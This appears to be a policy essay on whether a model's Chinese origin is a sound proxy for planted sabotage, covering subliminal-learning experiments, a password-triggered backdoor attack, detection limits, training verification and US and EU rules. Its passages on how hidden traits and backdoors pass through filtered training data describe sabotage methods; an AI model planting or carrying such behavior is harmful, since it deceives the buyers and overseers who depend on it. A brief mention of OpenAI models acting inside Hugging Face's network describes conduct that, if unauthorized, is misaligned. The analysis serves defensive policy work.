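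In their best-known experiment, the researchers told a teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of numbers in the required format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of them. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal about 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a teacher without the owl instruction had no such effect.

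A harmful trait transferred in the same way. The researchers trained a teacher on insecure code, which made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They then removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the rest gave harmful answers to about 10 percent of neutral questions, while the original model gave none.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student had different bases. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher did not reliably influence a student built on Qwen, for example. The mathematics suggests why. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and let Δ be the small change to the weights that gave the teacher its trait. For any text, let *J* be the table of numbers that describes how the model's output responds to a small change in each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's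 by about *J*Δ. A small training step toward the teacher's output moves the student's weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between that movement and the teacher's original change is

Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|²,

which can't be negative. Whatever the text is about, imitating the teacher never moves the student away from the trait, and usually moves it a little closer. If the models started from different weights, Δ describes a change to some other set of weights and the argument fails.

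Later studies disagree about how robust the effect is. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) found it fragile, since paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov and colleagues, 2026) reported a modified attack that worked between different models, survived paraphrasing of every training example, and could plant password-triggered behavior. That attack used deliberately prepared data, so it is better evidence about what a saboteur could do than about ordinary distillation.

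For a buyer, these results make it more important whether two models share a base. If a company fine-tunes Qwen on answers from a sabotaged version of Qwen, deleting every suspicious answer may not protect it. Filtering is more likely to work if the company fine-tunes Llama on the same answers, although *Phantom Transfer* suggests that it isn't guaranteed to.

### One model, several nationalities

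Suppose a software company in Ohio fine-tunes Qwen on 50,000 customer-service conversations generated by an American model and publishes the result under a new name. DeepSeek did nearly the reverse in 2025 when it fine-tuned Meta's Llama on answers from R1. The table shows how different rules would classify the two models.

| Rule | Qwen, fine-tuned in Ohio on an American model's answers | Llama, fine-tuned by DeepSeek on R1's answers |
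|---|---|---|
| Country of the base model's developer | Chinese | American |
| Country of the last developer to train it | American | Chinese |
| Country of the developer that did most of the computing | Chinese | American |
| Chinese if a Chinese developer trained it at any stage | Chinese | Chinese |
| Country of the model that wrote the fine-tuning data | American | Chinese |
| South Korea's test: domestic only if the developer trained it from scratch | Not American | Not Chinese |

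The computing rule clearly makes the Ohio model Chinese. If each conversation is 1,000 tokens long, the company trained it on 50 million tokens, compared with about 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3. But the same rule would make Composer 2 American if Cursor did three-quarters of the computing, and a developer could change a model's nationality by training it for longer.

Mint reports that the House committees' proposed federal ban would apply to "PRC-developed AI models." That phrase clearly covers Qwen, but it covers the Ohio model only if "developed" refers to the base model rather than the finished product. The same question arises under the American order against DeepSeek for products built on DeepSeek's models.

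The rule that counts every stage of training is the most relevant to planted behavior, because anyone who changed the weights could have hidden something in them. It also covers both models in the table, but it treats a model with one borrowed Chinese encoder the same as an unmodified copy of Qwen. An investigator can often check whether the rule applies by comparing weights, provided the developer shares the model's weights and the suspected ancestor's are public.

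A rule that also counted the origin of the training data would be much harder to apply. Kimi K3 would count as partly American if the American agencies are right about its training data, and an American model trained on Kimi's answers would count as partly Chinese. Any model whose developer had collected enough recent text from the web might also count as partly Chinese.

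## Is origin a rational guide when behavior cannot be checked?

A buyer who knows that a model is Chinese still has to decide how much that matters. People often judge by proxies when they can't observe what they care about. A car insurer can't watch a 19-year-old drive, so it sets the price partly by age. Buyers who avoid Chinese models can use origin as a proxy in the same way, without a proven case of sabotage or any dislike of China.

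### The case for using origin

Planted behavior could do serious damage in a model that writes code or operates a company's machines, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger will probably miss it. Interconnects describes companies' refusal to use a model as hard to accept at first, because the model is only a list of numbers. It later says that refusal could make sense for a large organization that can't eliminate the risk and expects it to grow.

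Origin is easier to check than behavior, at least when a developer releases a model under its own name. It is also plausibly connected to the danger, because the Chinese government hacks American infrastructure and could probably force a developer to help it. This doesn't prove that a particular model is unsafe, but if two models are equally good and cost the same, any real difference in risk is a reason for a buyer to choose the safer one.

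The choice is harder when the Chinese model is better or cheaper. The buyer then needs to know which model is riskier and by how much.

### When a proxy works well

An insurer can check its assumption about age against millions of claims, but buyers have no such record for planted behavior because nobody has publicly confirmed a case at a leading developer in any country. The link between Chinese origin and sabotage may be real, but so far people have only predicted it from motives and law, not measured it.

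A good proxy should also add little once better evidence is available. If the insurer puts a recorder in the car and learns how the 19-year-old brakes, it has much less reason to rely on his age. Similarly, a buyer who still rejects a Chinese model after it passes a test that would almost certainly have exposed planted behavior must have some other reason, such as politics or fear of losing access to updates.

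A model's origin is easier to hide than a driver's age. Cursor, for example, launched a model built on China's Kimi without naming its base. If buyers pay more for models with no Chinese label, sellers gain more by hiding a model's Chinese origin, so origin becomes a less reliable proxy as more people use it. An intelligence service could also adapt by sabotaging a model that doesn't look Chinese.

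If sabotage is rare, nearly all the models that a rule against Chinese origin excludes will be harmless. The rule then makes sense only if one sabotaged model would do more damage than losing many good ones.

### Judging people and judging companies

Economists use the term statistical discrimination for judging an individual by a group's average because information about the individual is poor. Edmund Phelps described it in a 1972 paper on hiring. In his model, an employer sees a test score *y* that reflects a worker's ability plus random error. If *m* is the average ability in the worker's group, the employer's best estimate of the worker's ability is

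*γy* + (1 − *γ*)*m*,

where *γ* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in ability. Suppose two workers both score 80, but one belongs to a group that averages 60 and the other to a group that averages 70. With a poor test (*γ* = 0.5), the employer should expect abilities of 70 and 75. With a good one (*γ* = 0.9), the estimates are 78 and 79. The better test nearly closes the gap, although the employer still takes the group into account.

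Distrust based on origin can also be self-fulfilling. In 1993 Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury showed that if employers expect a group to be unqualified, its members gain less from training, so fewer of them train and the employers are proved right. A Chinese developer could face a similar problem. Publishing its training data or paying for an outside audit would be expensive, and worthwhile only if it won customers. If foreign buyers reject every Chinese model, the developer will probably keep its data private, and buyers may take the secrecy as a sign of guilt.

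Philosophers have objected to statistical discrimination against people even when the statistics are accurate. People don't choose their race or nationality, and they may face the same rejection from every employer and landlord. Many also argue that people have a right to be treated as individuals. Frederick Schauer replied in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that nobody can avoid generalizing, since even an individual test relies on generalizations about what its results mean. He still thought some traits, especially race, call for special caution.

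These objections are weaker when applied to companies. A company has no feelings to hurt and no right to a particular customer's business. Its owners can sometimes change what causes the distrust, for example by publishing more about how they trained a model. And the reason to distrust a Chinese developer is that its government can give it orders, not that Chinese people are untrustworthy.

However, blaming even a company requires better evidence. In a 1986 essay, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a driver injured by an unidentified taxi in a town where one company ran 60 percent of the cabs. She argued that this percentage alone would not justify holding the company liable. By the same reasoning, origin alone doesn't justify accusing Alibaba of sabotage, though a hospital may still decide against Qwen because of it.

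China's intelligence law also applies to citizens, so a cautious manager might extend the argument from Chinese companies to a Chinese engineer working in Toronto. The manager would then be judging a person by nationality, and all the objections to doing so would apply.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can combine origin with a test result. The numbers in this example are all invented. Model A comes from a country the buyer distrusts and has a 0.5 percent chance of containing planted behavior. Model B comes from a country the buyer trusts more and has a 0.05 percent chance.

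If 500 of 100,000 models like A contained planted behavior, a test that never raises a false alarm but catches only 30 percent of sabotaged models would find 150 and miss 350. All 99,500 harmless models would also pass, so a model that passed would still have about a 0.35 percent chance of being sabotaged. If the test caught 95 percent instead, it would miss only 25, and the chance would fall to about 0.025 percent. If A passed that test, it would be a safer choice than an untested B.

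The buyer's expected loss in the table is each chance multiplied by the damage that planted behavior would do. The calculation assumes that planted behavior would certainly harm this buyer.

| Model | Test it has passed | Chance of planted behavior | Expected loss if the harm is $10 million | Expected loss if the harm is $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0.5% | $50,000 | $5 million |
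| A | Catches 30% of cases | 0.35% | $35,000 | $3.5 million |
| A | Catches 95% of cases | 0.025% | $2,500 | $250,000 |
| B | None | 0.05% | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| B | Catches 95% of cases | 0.0025% | $250 | $25,000 |

If neither model has been tested and the potential harm is $10 million, choosing A adds $45,000 to the buyer's expected losses, so A is the better choice only if it saves more than that. If A saves $200,000, it is the better choice for companies that could lose up to about $44 million. Above that, B is better. For a company that could lose $1 billion, for example, A adds $4.5 million to expected losses.

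The test would have to catch about 90 percent of sabotaged models to bring A's risk down to that of an untested B. If both models pass a test that catches 95 percent, A is still ten times as likely as B to be sabotaged, but the difference in expected loss falls from $45,000 to about $2,300 when the harm is $10 million. Origin therefore still affects the risk after a good test, but the difference can be too small to matter for many purchases.

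Few companies could be sure that planted behavior would reach them. If there were a 1 in 20 chance that it would harm the buyer, the $45,000 threshold would fall to $2,250. But a company that would go bankrupt from a $1 billion loss has good reason to pay more than the expected loss to avoid that risk.

Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about stakes, but without calculations. The investment firm, which has a financial interest in AI companies, thinks the risk of a hidden backdoor may be acceptable in many consumer products but not in defense, intelligence or critical infrastructure.

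Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points out a difficulty with that division, since code written for a start-up may later end up with a defense contractor. If the code contained a planted flaw, the start-up might lose $10 million and the contractor's customers far more. A start-up that counted only its own losses would choose A too readily. This is an argument for government rules even if every buyer calculates correctly.

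### Objections to the calculation

The most damaging objection is that the starting probabilities are guesses. The buyer can use Bayes' rule to revise them, but not to show that they were reasonable. If A's chance of planted behavior were 0.1 percent, the buyer should choose A for any saving above $5,000. At 5 percent, the saving would have to exceed $495,000.

Refusing to guess doesn't solve the problem, though. A company that could lose $10 million and accepts A to save $20,000 is acting as if the difference in risk were below 0.2 percentage points. Calculating this threshold gives its engineers a specific figure to debate. If they can't tell whether the true difference is above or below it, they have learned that the decision depends on something they don't know.

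A single figure for a whole country also ignores differences between its developers, such as their state ties and internal controls. Suppose ten Chinese developers have an average risk of 0.5 percent. Nine of them might have a risk of 0.05 percent, the same as B's, and the tenth a risk of 4.55 percent. A buyer who applied the average to all ten would overestimate the risk from the nine tenfold and underestimate the risk from the tenth about ninefold. The average is still the best available estimate if the buyer can't tell the developers apart.

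Distrust of one country can also lead buyers to trust another too much. American and European developers could plant hidden behavior too. Suppose A, a Chinese model, has a 0.5% chance of being sabotaged, and B, which isn't Chinese, has a 0.05% chance. A company runs A in a closed folder, where sabotage could cost it $10 million, but gives B an administrator's password because of its origin, so sabotage could cost $1 billion. The expected loss would be $50,000 from A and $500,000 from B.

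An American model can cause damage without sabotage, as Hugging Face discovered in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) said it was working with outside advisers to find out what its models had done inside Hugging Face's network and whether they had affected anyone else.

### What Hugging Face would have lost

The same incident shows what a user can lose by wrongly distrusting a model. Hugging Face turned to Z.ai's GLM 5.2 after the safeguards on leading hosted models blocked its requests. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), those safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face didn't name the models, but Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that one came from a leading American company.

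Investigators used GLM to reconstruct the order of events, identify the passwords and other credentials that the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The work took hours, when it would usually take days. Because they ran the model themselves, neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company's systems.

In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) argues that a ban on Chinese models would have prevented an American company from defending its own network. He accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors, but warns policymakers against sorting models into good and bad by country. He wants them to compare the risks and benefits in particular situations.

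Sherman probably overstates how much a ban would have hurt the investigation. He assumes that Hugging Face could have used only the American models it had already tried, but it could also have downloaded an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss. That would have avoided the filters on hosted services, though the model itself might have refused some of the work or done it less well than GLM. Nobody has published a comparison, so working without GLM might have delayed the investigation by several days or hardly at all.

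The successful outcome also doesn't show that using GLM was risk-free. Hugging Face depends on people sharing open-weight models, so it had a business reason to tell this story. Its advice is still useful. It recommends that companies vet a capable model they can run themselves, and that they do this before an emergency, while they have time to compare alternatives.

### TikTok v. Garland

In June 2024, before the current dispute over AI, the U.S. Commerce Department banned antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky because of its ties to Russia's government. According to Just Security, the department based the ban on Russian laws that compel cooperation with the intelligence services and on the software's deep access to users' computers, not on how well the product worked. But antivirus software receives constant updates, so Kaspersky could have changed it after customers installed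 it. This makes the ban a better precedent for hosted models than for downloaded weights.

The US Supreme Court considered a similar argument in January 2025. Congress had passed a law that would in effect ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, gave up control of it. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, the justices unanimously upheld the law as it applied to TikTok.

TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the app's user data because it had better ways to get such information. Open weights look like a poor means of sabotage for the same reason. The Court answered that judges owe "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions, especially about national security. The government needed only to draw a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, even if China had not yet used ByteDance to obtain the data.

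The decision therefore supports acting on a foreign government's power over a company before anyone has proved abuse. But the justices asked whether Congress's judgment was reasonable, not whether it was correct, so a buyer choosing between Qwen and Llama can't treat their answer as an estimate of the risk.

The Court also relied on much more than nationality. It emphasized TikTok's scale, its susceptibility to Chinese control, and the "vast swaths" of sensitive data it collected from 170 million American users. Someone who downloads Qwen sends Alibaba no data, so the main reason for upholding the law doesn't apply to Qwen. The justices stressed the "inherent narrowness" of their decision and said a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry.

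The government also feared that China could secretly change what TikTok showed people, which is closer to the concern about planted behavior. The Court didn't decide whether this fear would have justified the law, because it found that Congress would have acted on the data concern alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed that restraint, writing that "one man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" His objection might protect a model's political slant, but it is a much less persuasive defense of a hidden flaw in a login page.

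TikTok could escape the ban if ByteDance gave up control of it and ended any cooperation over the recommendation algorithm. That remedy wouldn't work as well for model weights. If Alibaba sold its Qwen business to an American company, Chinese officials would have less power over future versions, but anything already planted in the existing models would remain.

The justices based their decision on the public record, not on the classified evidence the government had submitted. Gorsuch noted that the other side has no chance to show that secret evidence is untrue. Zhipu faces the same difficulty with the classified annex to the House committees' report on Chinese models.

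### The European Union's high-risk suppliers

European officials have generally avoided naming countries. In January 2020, the European Commission recommended that governments limit 5G network equipment from "high-risk suppliers" but named no company or country, according to Elektroniktidningen's *EU-domstolen*. In practice, the term meant Huawei, ZTE and other Chinese manufacturers.

The European Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), a January proposal, would turn this approach into binding law. It concerns what officials call non-technical risks, which the law firm Freshfields (2026) explains are risks from a foreign government's influence over a supplier, including concealed vulnerabilities. The articles on suppliers refer to "ICT components" without mentioning AI models, so it is unclear whether they would cover downloaded weights.

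The Commission would begin by examining a country's laws and conduct. It would consider whether the country requires companies to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them, whether independent sources have shown that this happens in practice, and whether the country lacks effective courts and democratic controls that could correct the problem. It would also consider whether hackers controlled from the country have carried out attacks that its government is unable or unwilling to help stop.

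China fits this description closely because of its rules on reporting flaws, its lack of independent courts and its state-backed hacking. But the Commission could also apply the criteria to other countries, and could remove China from its list if the facts changed. The criteria are better than a rule that only names China because officials have to explain what makes the country dangerous.

Once the Commission has designated a country, nationality matters again. Officials would look at where a supplier is established and who owns and controls it. The supplier could dispute those facts, but a clean record would not keep it off the list of high-risk suppliers. Control by a citizen of the designated country would be enough to put it there. If China were designated, a software company in Paris could be listed because its owner is a Chinese citizen, even if she has lived in France for 20 years.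 Officials would then come close to judging a person rather than a company.

A listed supplier could ask for an exemption from the bans on use and public purchasing. It would need "clear evidence" that its safeguards prevent "any possible exercise of undue interference" by the designated country. A developer with all its engineers in Hangzhou could hardly prove that. The Commission would also have nine months to decide, and by then the developer might have replaced the model.

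The proposal would bar high-risk suppliers from holding European cybersecurity certificates, and the exemption doesn't cover this restriction. The ban would deny them one way to provide better evidence about their products. If origin is only a substitute for such evidence, a supplier should be able to apply for a certificate and be judged on the results.

The proposal is more careful about the drawbacks of bans. They would cover only the most important systems in sectors such as energy and health. Before imposing one, the Commission would have to assess the economic effects and whether other suppliers are available. Instead of a ban, it could require operators to test products, isolate parts of their networks or disable remote access. In the worked example, these measures would reduce the possible harm or improve the test without changing anyone's estimate of the country.

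European governments have not settled how this should work. Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026) reports that in May they asked for a clearer method of identifying high-risk suppliers, and that several doubted whether the EU had the power to pass the law. The European Parliament's industry committee plans to vote on it in January 2027, before the full Parliament votes, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework* (2026).

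A case from Estonia has tested how far a national government can go. Estonian authorities gave the telephone company Elisa only a temporary permit to keep using Huawei equipment. Their main reason was that Huawei had made it, rather than any specific technical defect, according to Just Security's *Cybersecurity Meets Geopolitics at Top EU Court*.

In March 2026 Tamara Ćapeta, an adviser to the EU's highest court, proposed that governments may exclude equipment because its manufacturer poses a security risk, if the measures are proportionate (Court of Justice of the European Union). Her opinion doesn't bind the judges. They had not yet ruled in July, when a Bucharest court suspended Huawei's case against Romania to wait for their decision (Moise, 2026, *Procesul Huawei împotriva statului român a fost suspendat*).

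The adviser also thought that governments need not compensate companies that have to replace equipment, according to Elektroniktidningen. But in June a Danish court ordered the state to pay the network operator TDC NET about $12 million because the removal of its Huawei equipment had gone beyond ordinary regulation, according to Xu (2026), in *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m*. Governments that have to pay such compensation have a stronger reason to check whether the risk justifies the cost.

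## Can verification replace nationality in rules and purchasing?

Better checks on a model should make its developer's nationality matter less. But "verified" can mean that the file is the one the developer published, that the developer's account of the model's training is true, or that the model behaves safely. A model can pass the first two checks and still contain planted behavior.

### Checking the file

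A developer can identify a file by its hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. A buyer calculates the hash of the downloaded copy and compares it with the one the developer published. Uren reports that DoorDash told the House committees it checks its model files this way.

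An intruder who takes over the developer's web page could replace both the file and the hash, so a careful developer also digitally signs the hash with a secret key. Buyers check the signature with a matching public key. Nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature for an altered file. Buyers still have to be sure that the public key belongs to the developer.

Signing is a mature technology that software companies have used for decades. It protects buyers from a stranger who uploads a poisoned copy of Qwen under Qwen's name, although Zingg and colleagues note that many users don't compare hashes. DoorDash also accepts only secure file formats. Some models on Hugging Face contain malicious code that runs when a user loads the model, and a format that stores only data prevents this.

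If Alibaba had trained Qwen to leave login checks out of the code it writes, its signature on the file would still be valid, because a signature proves only who published the file. That has some value, since Alibaba could not then blame an unknown uploader.

A hash also lets buyers use other people's tests. A laboratory can publish the hash of the file it tested, and a buyer can confirm that its own copy is the same. But if the buyer fine-tunes or compresses the model, the hash changes and the laboratory's results may no longer apply.

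### Checking the training history

Comparing weights can confirm that two models share a base, but for the training data buyers usually have only the developer's own description.

Software users can check whether a program came from its published source code by rebuilding it and comparing the two versions bit by bit. Zingg and colleagues explain that this doesn't work for language models. Retraining a leading model would cost too much, and a second run would almost certainly produce different weights.

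One cause of these differences is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it instead adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. AI chips add many numbers at once in an order that can vary, and the small differences grow during training.

Researchers have proposed several ways around this. In one, proof-of-learning, the developer saves copies of the weights during training and records the data used between one copy and the next. A checker reruns some of that training and sees whether the results are close to the saved weights. Zingg and colleagues consider the method too fragile to rely on.

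Spot checks are also poorly suited to finding sabotage. Suppose a developer uses poisoned data in 10 of 100,000 training steps. A checker who repeats 1,000 randomly chosen steps has only about a 10 percent chance of repeating any of the poisoned ones.

Verifiable training controls the rounding so that a checker who repeats the training gets exactly the same weights. It has worked for models with about 1 billion parameters, far fewer than Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion, but it requires a great deal of computing from the checker.

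A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove mathematically, without revealing the data, that a certain training process produced the weights. This would suit developers that can't publish copyrighted text, but producing the proof still takes too much computation to be practical.

Attested training is probably the most promising method. The developer trains the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer designed to stop even the machine's owner from interfering. The hardware calculates a hash of the training code and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. The code then records hashes of the training data and the finished weights. A buyer can compare these hashes with what the developer published.

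Researchers have so far demonstrated attested training only on small models and for fine-tuning. Zingg and colleagues think this limit may soon disappear, because Nvidia has extended the protection to its AI chips. But the buyer then has to trust the chipmaker, which also has a nationality. A signature from Nvidia wouldn't reassure a Chinese ministry that suspects the company's chips contain backdoors, and one from Huawei might not reassure an American agency.

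At most, these methods show which code and data produced the weights. A proof would still be valid if the data included 250 poisoned documents. It would also cover only one stage of training, so each organization that handled the model would have to provide its own. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through many organizations in several countries, and that any of these organizations could add a backdoor.

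### Would publishing the training data help?

Some developers already publish most or all of their training data and code as well as their weights. They include the American nonprofit Ai2, which makes OLMo, and the Swiss developers of Apertus. If secrecy were the main reason to distrust Chinese models, Alibaba could answer its critics by publishing its training data and code too.

Zingg and colleagues argue that publishing training data would help less than people expect. A saboteur could publish clean data but train on a slightly different set, and outsiders have no practical way to check that the published data produced the weights.

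Training data would also be too large to inspect thoroughly, even if the developer published it honestly. Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens, for example, come to roughly 27 trillion words. Reading them at 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would take one person about 900,000 years. Software can search faster, but its users have to know what to look for, and poisoned documents don't need to contain the harmful text word for word.

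Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and the pages at those addresses can change after the developer has collected them. Developers also often train on text written by other models, which can pass on hidden traits. Much of the later training data for Nvidia's Nemotron, for example, came from language models.

Open data still has benefits. A buyer can search it for the answers to public tests and so learn whether a high score reflects ability or memorization. If someone discovers a trigger, investigators can search the data for its source. Zingg and colleagues accept that publishing the data forces a dishonest developer to hide its work more carefully, but doubt this deters much while the chance of detection is low.

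They also suggest a way to reduce a developer's control over its training data. The developer would publish the hash of a large collection of documents, and a public source of random numbers would then determine which ones to use and in what order. If this selected 10 percent of the documents, a saboteur who needed 250 poisoned ones would have to put about 2,500 in the collection, where inspectors would be more likely to notice them. Outsiders would also need a method such as attested training to confirm that the developer used the selected documents.

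### Checking the behavior

Testing is the only one of these checks that examines what the model does. For ordinary faults, if a company runs *n* randomly chosen examples of its own work through a model and sees no failures, it can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A million tests without a failure would put the rate below about 3 in a million. At that limit, an assistant with 80,000 exchanges a day, like Airbnb's, could still fail about 88 times a year.

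This reasoning applies only while future requests resemble the tested ones. If the trigger were a date next year, a million tests today wouldn't reveal it.

Specialized detectors look for signs of a backdoor in a model's answers or its weights. Zingg and colleagues report that both approaches have worked in experiments but often fail, especially when the poisoned behavior doesn't depend on a trigger. Theorists have also shown that a backdoor can be made provably undetectable, even to a tester who has the weights.

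Policy writers disagree about how much testing can show. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* lists the presence of backdoors among the things testers can measure, but Fedasiuk writes that no certification can guarantee that a model has no backdoors.

Fedasiuk is right about guarantees, but laboratories could measure how good their inspectors are. They could plant backdoors in some copies of a model, mix them with clean copies, and count how many of the altered copies the inspectors found. Buyers need such a detection rate to judge how much a passed test should reduce their suspicion. The rate would apply only to the kinds of backdoor the laboratory planted.

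Testing also takes money and official support. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* estimates that $60 million a year would pay for regular government evaluations, including tests of Chinese models. Its author, a former State Department official, says that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release but that the results went unpublished for months. Microsoft is the only major cloud provider that has publicly claimed it tested a particular Chinese model. The company now says in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft."

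### The American order against DeepSeek

The strictest American rule on a Chinese AI developer, Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01 against DeepSeek, doesn't depend on any of these checks. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed it on July 24, 2026, and his department published it on October 20. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) and the law firm Wiley's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (Legal 500, 2026) give that signing date, but CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates Mullin's letter to June 26.

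The order requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying products from DeepSeek and its affiliates and to remove any they already use. Agencies must also remove "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations." This wording probably covers R1 1776, even though Perplexity, an American company, retrained it. The order doesn't cover Qwen or Kimi, so an agency could replace DeepSeek with another Chinese model and comply.

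Most of the department's reasons concern DeepSeek's hosted service and its app. According to Bot Mutiny, the order says that DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the government has wide authority to access companies' systems. It also says that DeepSeek collects personal information when users create accounts, may track their devices, and could transfer sensitive prompts to China. None of this applies to an agency that runs the weights on its own isolated server, but the order would still require the agency to remove them.

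Only two of the reported grounds concern the weights. The first is the order's claim that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities," but IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* reports that the research cited alongside this claim found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. The second is the department's warning, reported by MeriTalk, about inaccurate, biased or harmful answers, but models from any country can give such answers.

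Standard clauses in many civilian contracts also require a company to make a reasonable inquiry into whether it or a subcontractor has supplied DeepSeek products to the government or used them while doing the work. The company must report any it finds, such as a subcontractor's coding tool that runs on DeepSeek, within three business days.

The order doesn't apply to national security systems. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence have issued their own orders against DeepSeek that include no reasons. The civilian order is broader because it also covers products developed with DeepSeek's models.

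Civilian agencies had 60 days to ask for an exception. If that period began on July 24, it ended four weeks before the order was published. Agencies had to give a compelling reason, such as a mission they couldn't otherwise carry out, and could propose other ways to reduce the risk. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products*, the secretary must review the order every year, which at least gives officials a chance to consider better evidence.

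The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, the law behind the order, doesn't single out China, although a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security (Boston 25 News). Under the act, an interagency council reviews suppliers and recommends which to exclude (Inside Government Contracts, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025). The first order was against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company (PilieroMazza, *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*).

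### Rules about apps and privacy

Earlier restrictions mostly concerned DeepSeek's app. In February 2025, New York banned it from state devices and networks because of fears about surveillance and censorship, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Texas and Virginia adopted similar bans. A federal measure described by ETO AGORA bars the "DeepSeek application," or any successor application or service, from intelligence agencies' national security systems. This wording less clearly covers weights an agency runs itself.

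Foreign governments have also concentrated on the hosted service. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek after finding its answers about privacy "totally insufficient," according to TechRadar's *More US government departments ban controversial AI model DeepSeek*. Australia barred DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from federal government systems in February 2025. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app that month and allowed them again in April, after DeepSeek changed its privacy practices.

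South Korea's privacy rule depended on practices that DeepSeek could correct and officials could check. A rule based on nationality gives a developer nothing to correct. However, a privacy rule does not address behavior planted in a downloaded model.

### The House report's recommendations

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party want to go much further than the DeepSeek order. Their November 2026 report makes 12 recommendations. According to Yeni Şafak, the committees would ban all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and bar the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them. Congress hasn't enacted any of these recommendations.

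Besides the model-origin standard and the AI bill of materials, the committees recommend systematic evaluation of Chinese models and an independent board to investigate serious AI incidents. Both would improve verification, and the board could help establish whether a harmful flaw was deliberate.

The evaluations would have little effect on federal purchasing if the ban applied regardless of their results. They would be more useful to private companies, which could still choose a Chinese model.

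The committees also recommend helping American developers compete. Mint reports that a national open-weight program would offer public computing power, shared evaluation facilities, and lawful access to leading American models for training. Uren considers a good domestic alternative essential because American companies will otherwise keep choosing Chinese models.

### Four ways to write the rule

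Banning models by country is the simplest approach. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes as a precedent a January 2025 American rule that restricts connected-vehicle technology from suppliers under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. Fedasiuk argues that a general ban on Chinese models would be unenforceable, because dozens of websites hold copies, and that it would also cover thousands of derivatives made by people with no connection to China's security services. His enforcement argument applies less to a ban limited to federal contractors, because the government can audit and penalize them.

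Officials could instead list particular firms, as they did with DeepSeek and Kaspersky, which lets them use evidence about each developer's state ties. But politics can influence a list too. In March 2026, when the Pentagon was moving to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) pointed out that the Pentagon had not placed similar restrictions on Chinese rivals.

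Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes the same tests for every model, American or Chinese. A model could enter the American market only after passing tests for dangerous hacking ability, help with biological weapons, and escape from human control. Regulators could withdraw it if later tests found a problem. According to the article, China already reviews AI models before developers can offer them to its public.

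These tests would do little to detect sabotage. A version of Qwen that left login checks out of one electricity company's software could pass all of them. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* also proposes testing for backdoors, political slant and resistance to hijacking. It says any model that meets such standards should count as safe, but expects no current Chinese model to come close to meeting them.

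The two articles disagree most about what testing is for. *Regulate, Don't Ban* would let a Chinese model compete on equal terms once it passed, and regards restrictions on Chinese models alone as protectionism. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* would use the results to justify restrictions and tighten export controls to weaken Chinese developers. One of its options, modeled on the Kaspersky ban, would exclude particular developers because of their ties to Chinese security services.

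Because nobody can recall published weights, the tests in either proposal would be most useful before publication. Casper and colleagues discuss staged release, in which a developer gives outsiders limited access before publishing the weights. A Chinese developer might refuse to cooperate, but regulators could still test its model after publication and keep it out of American cloud services.

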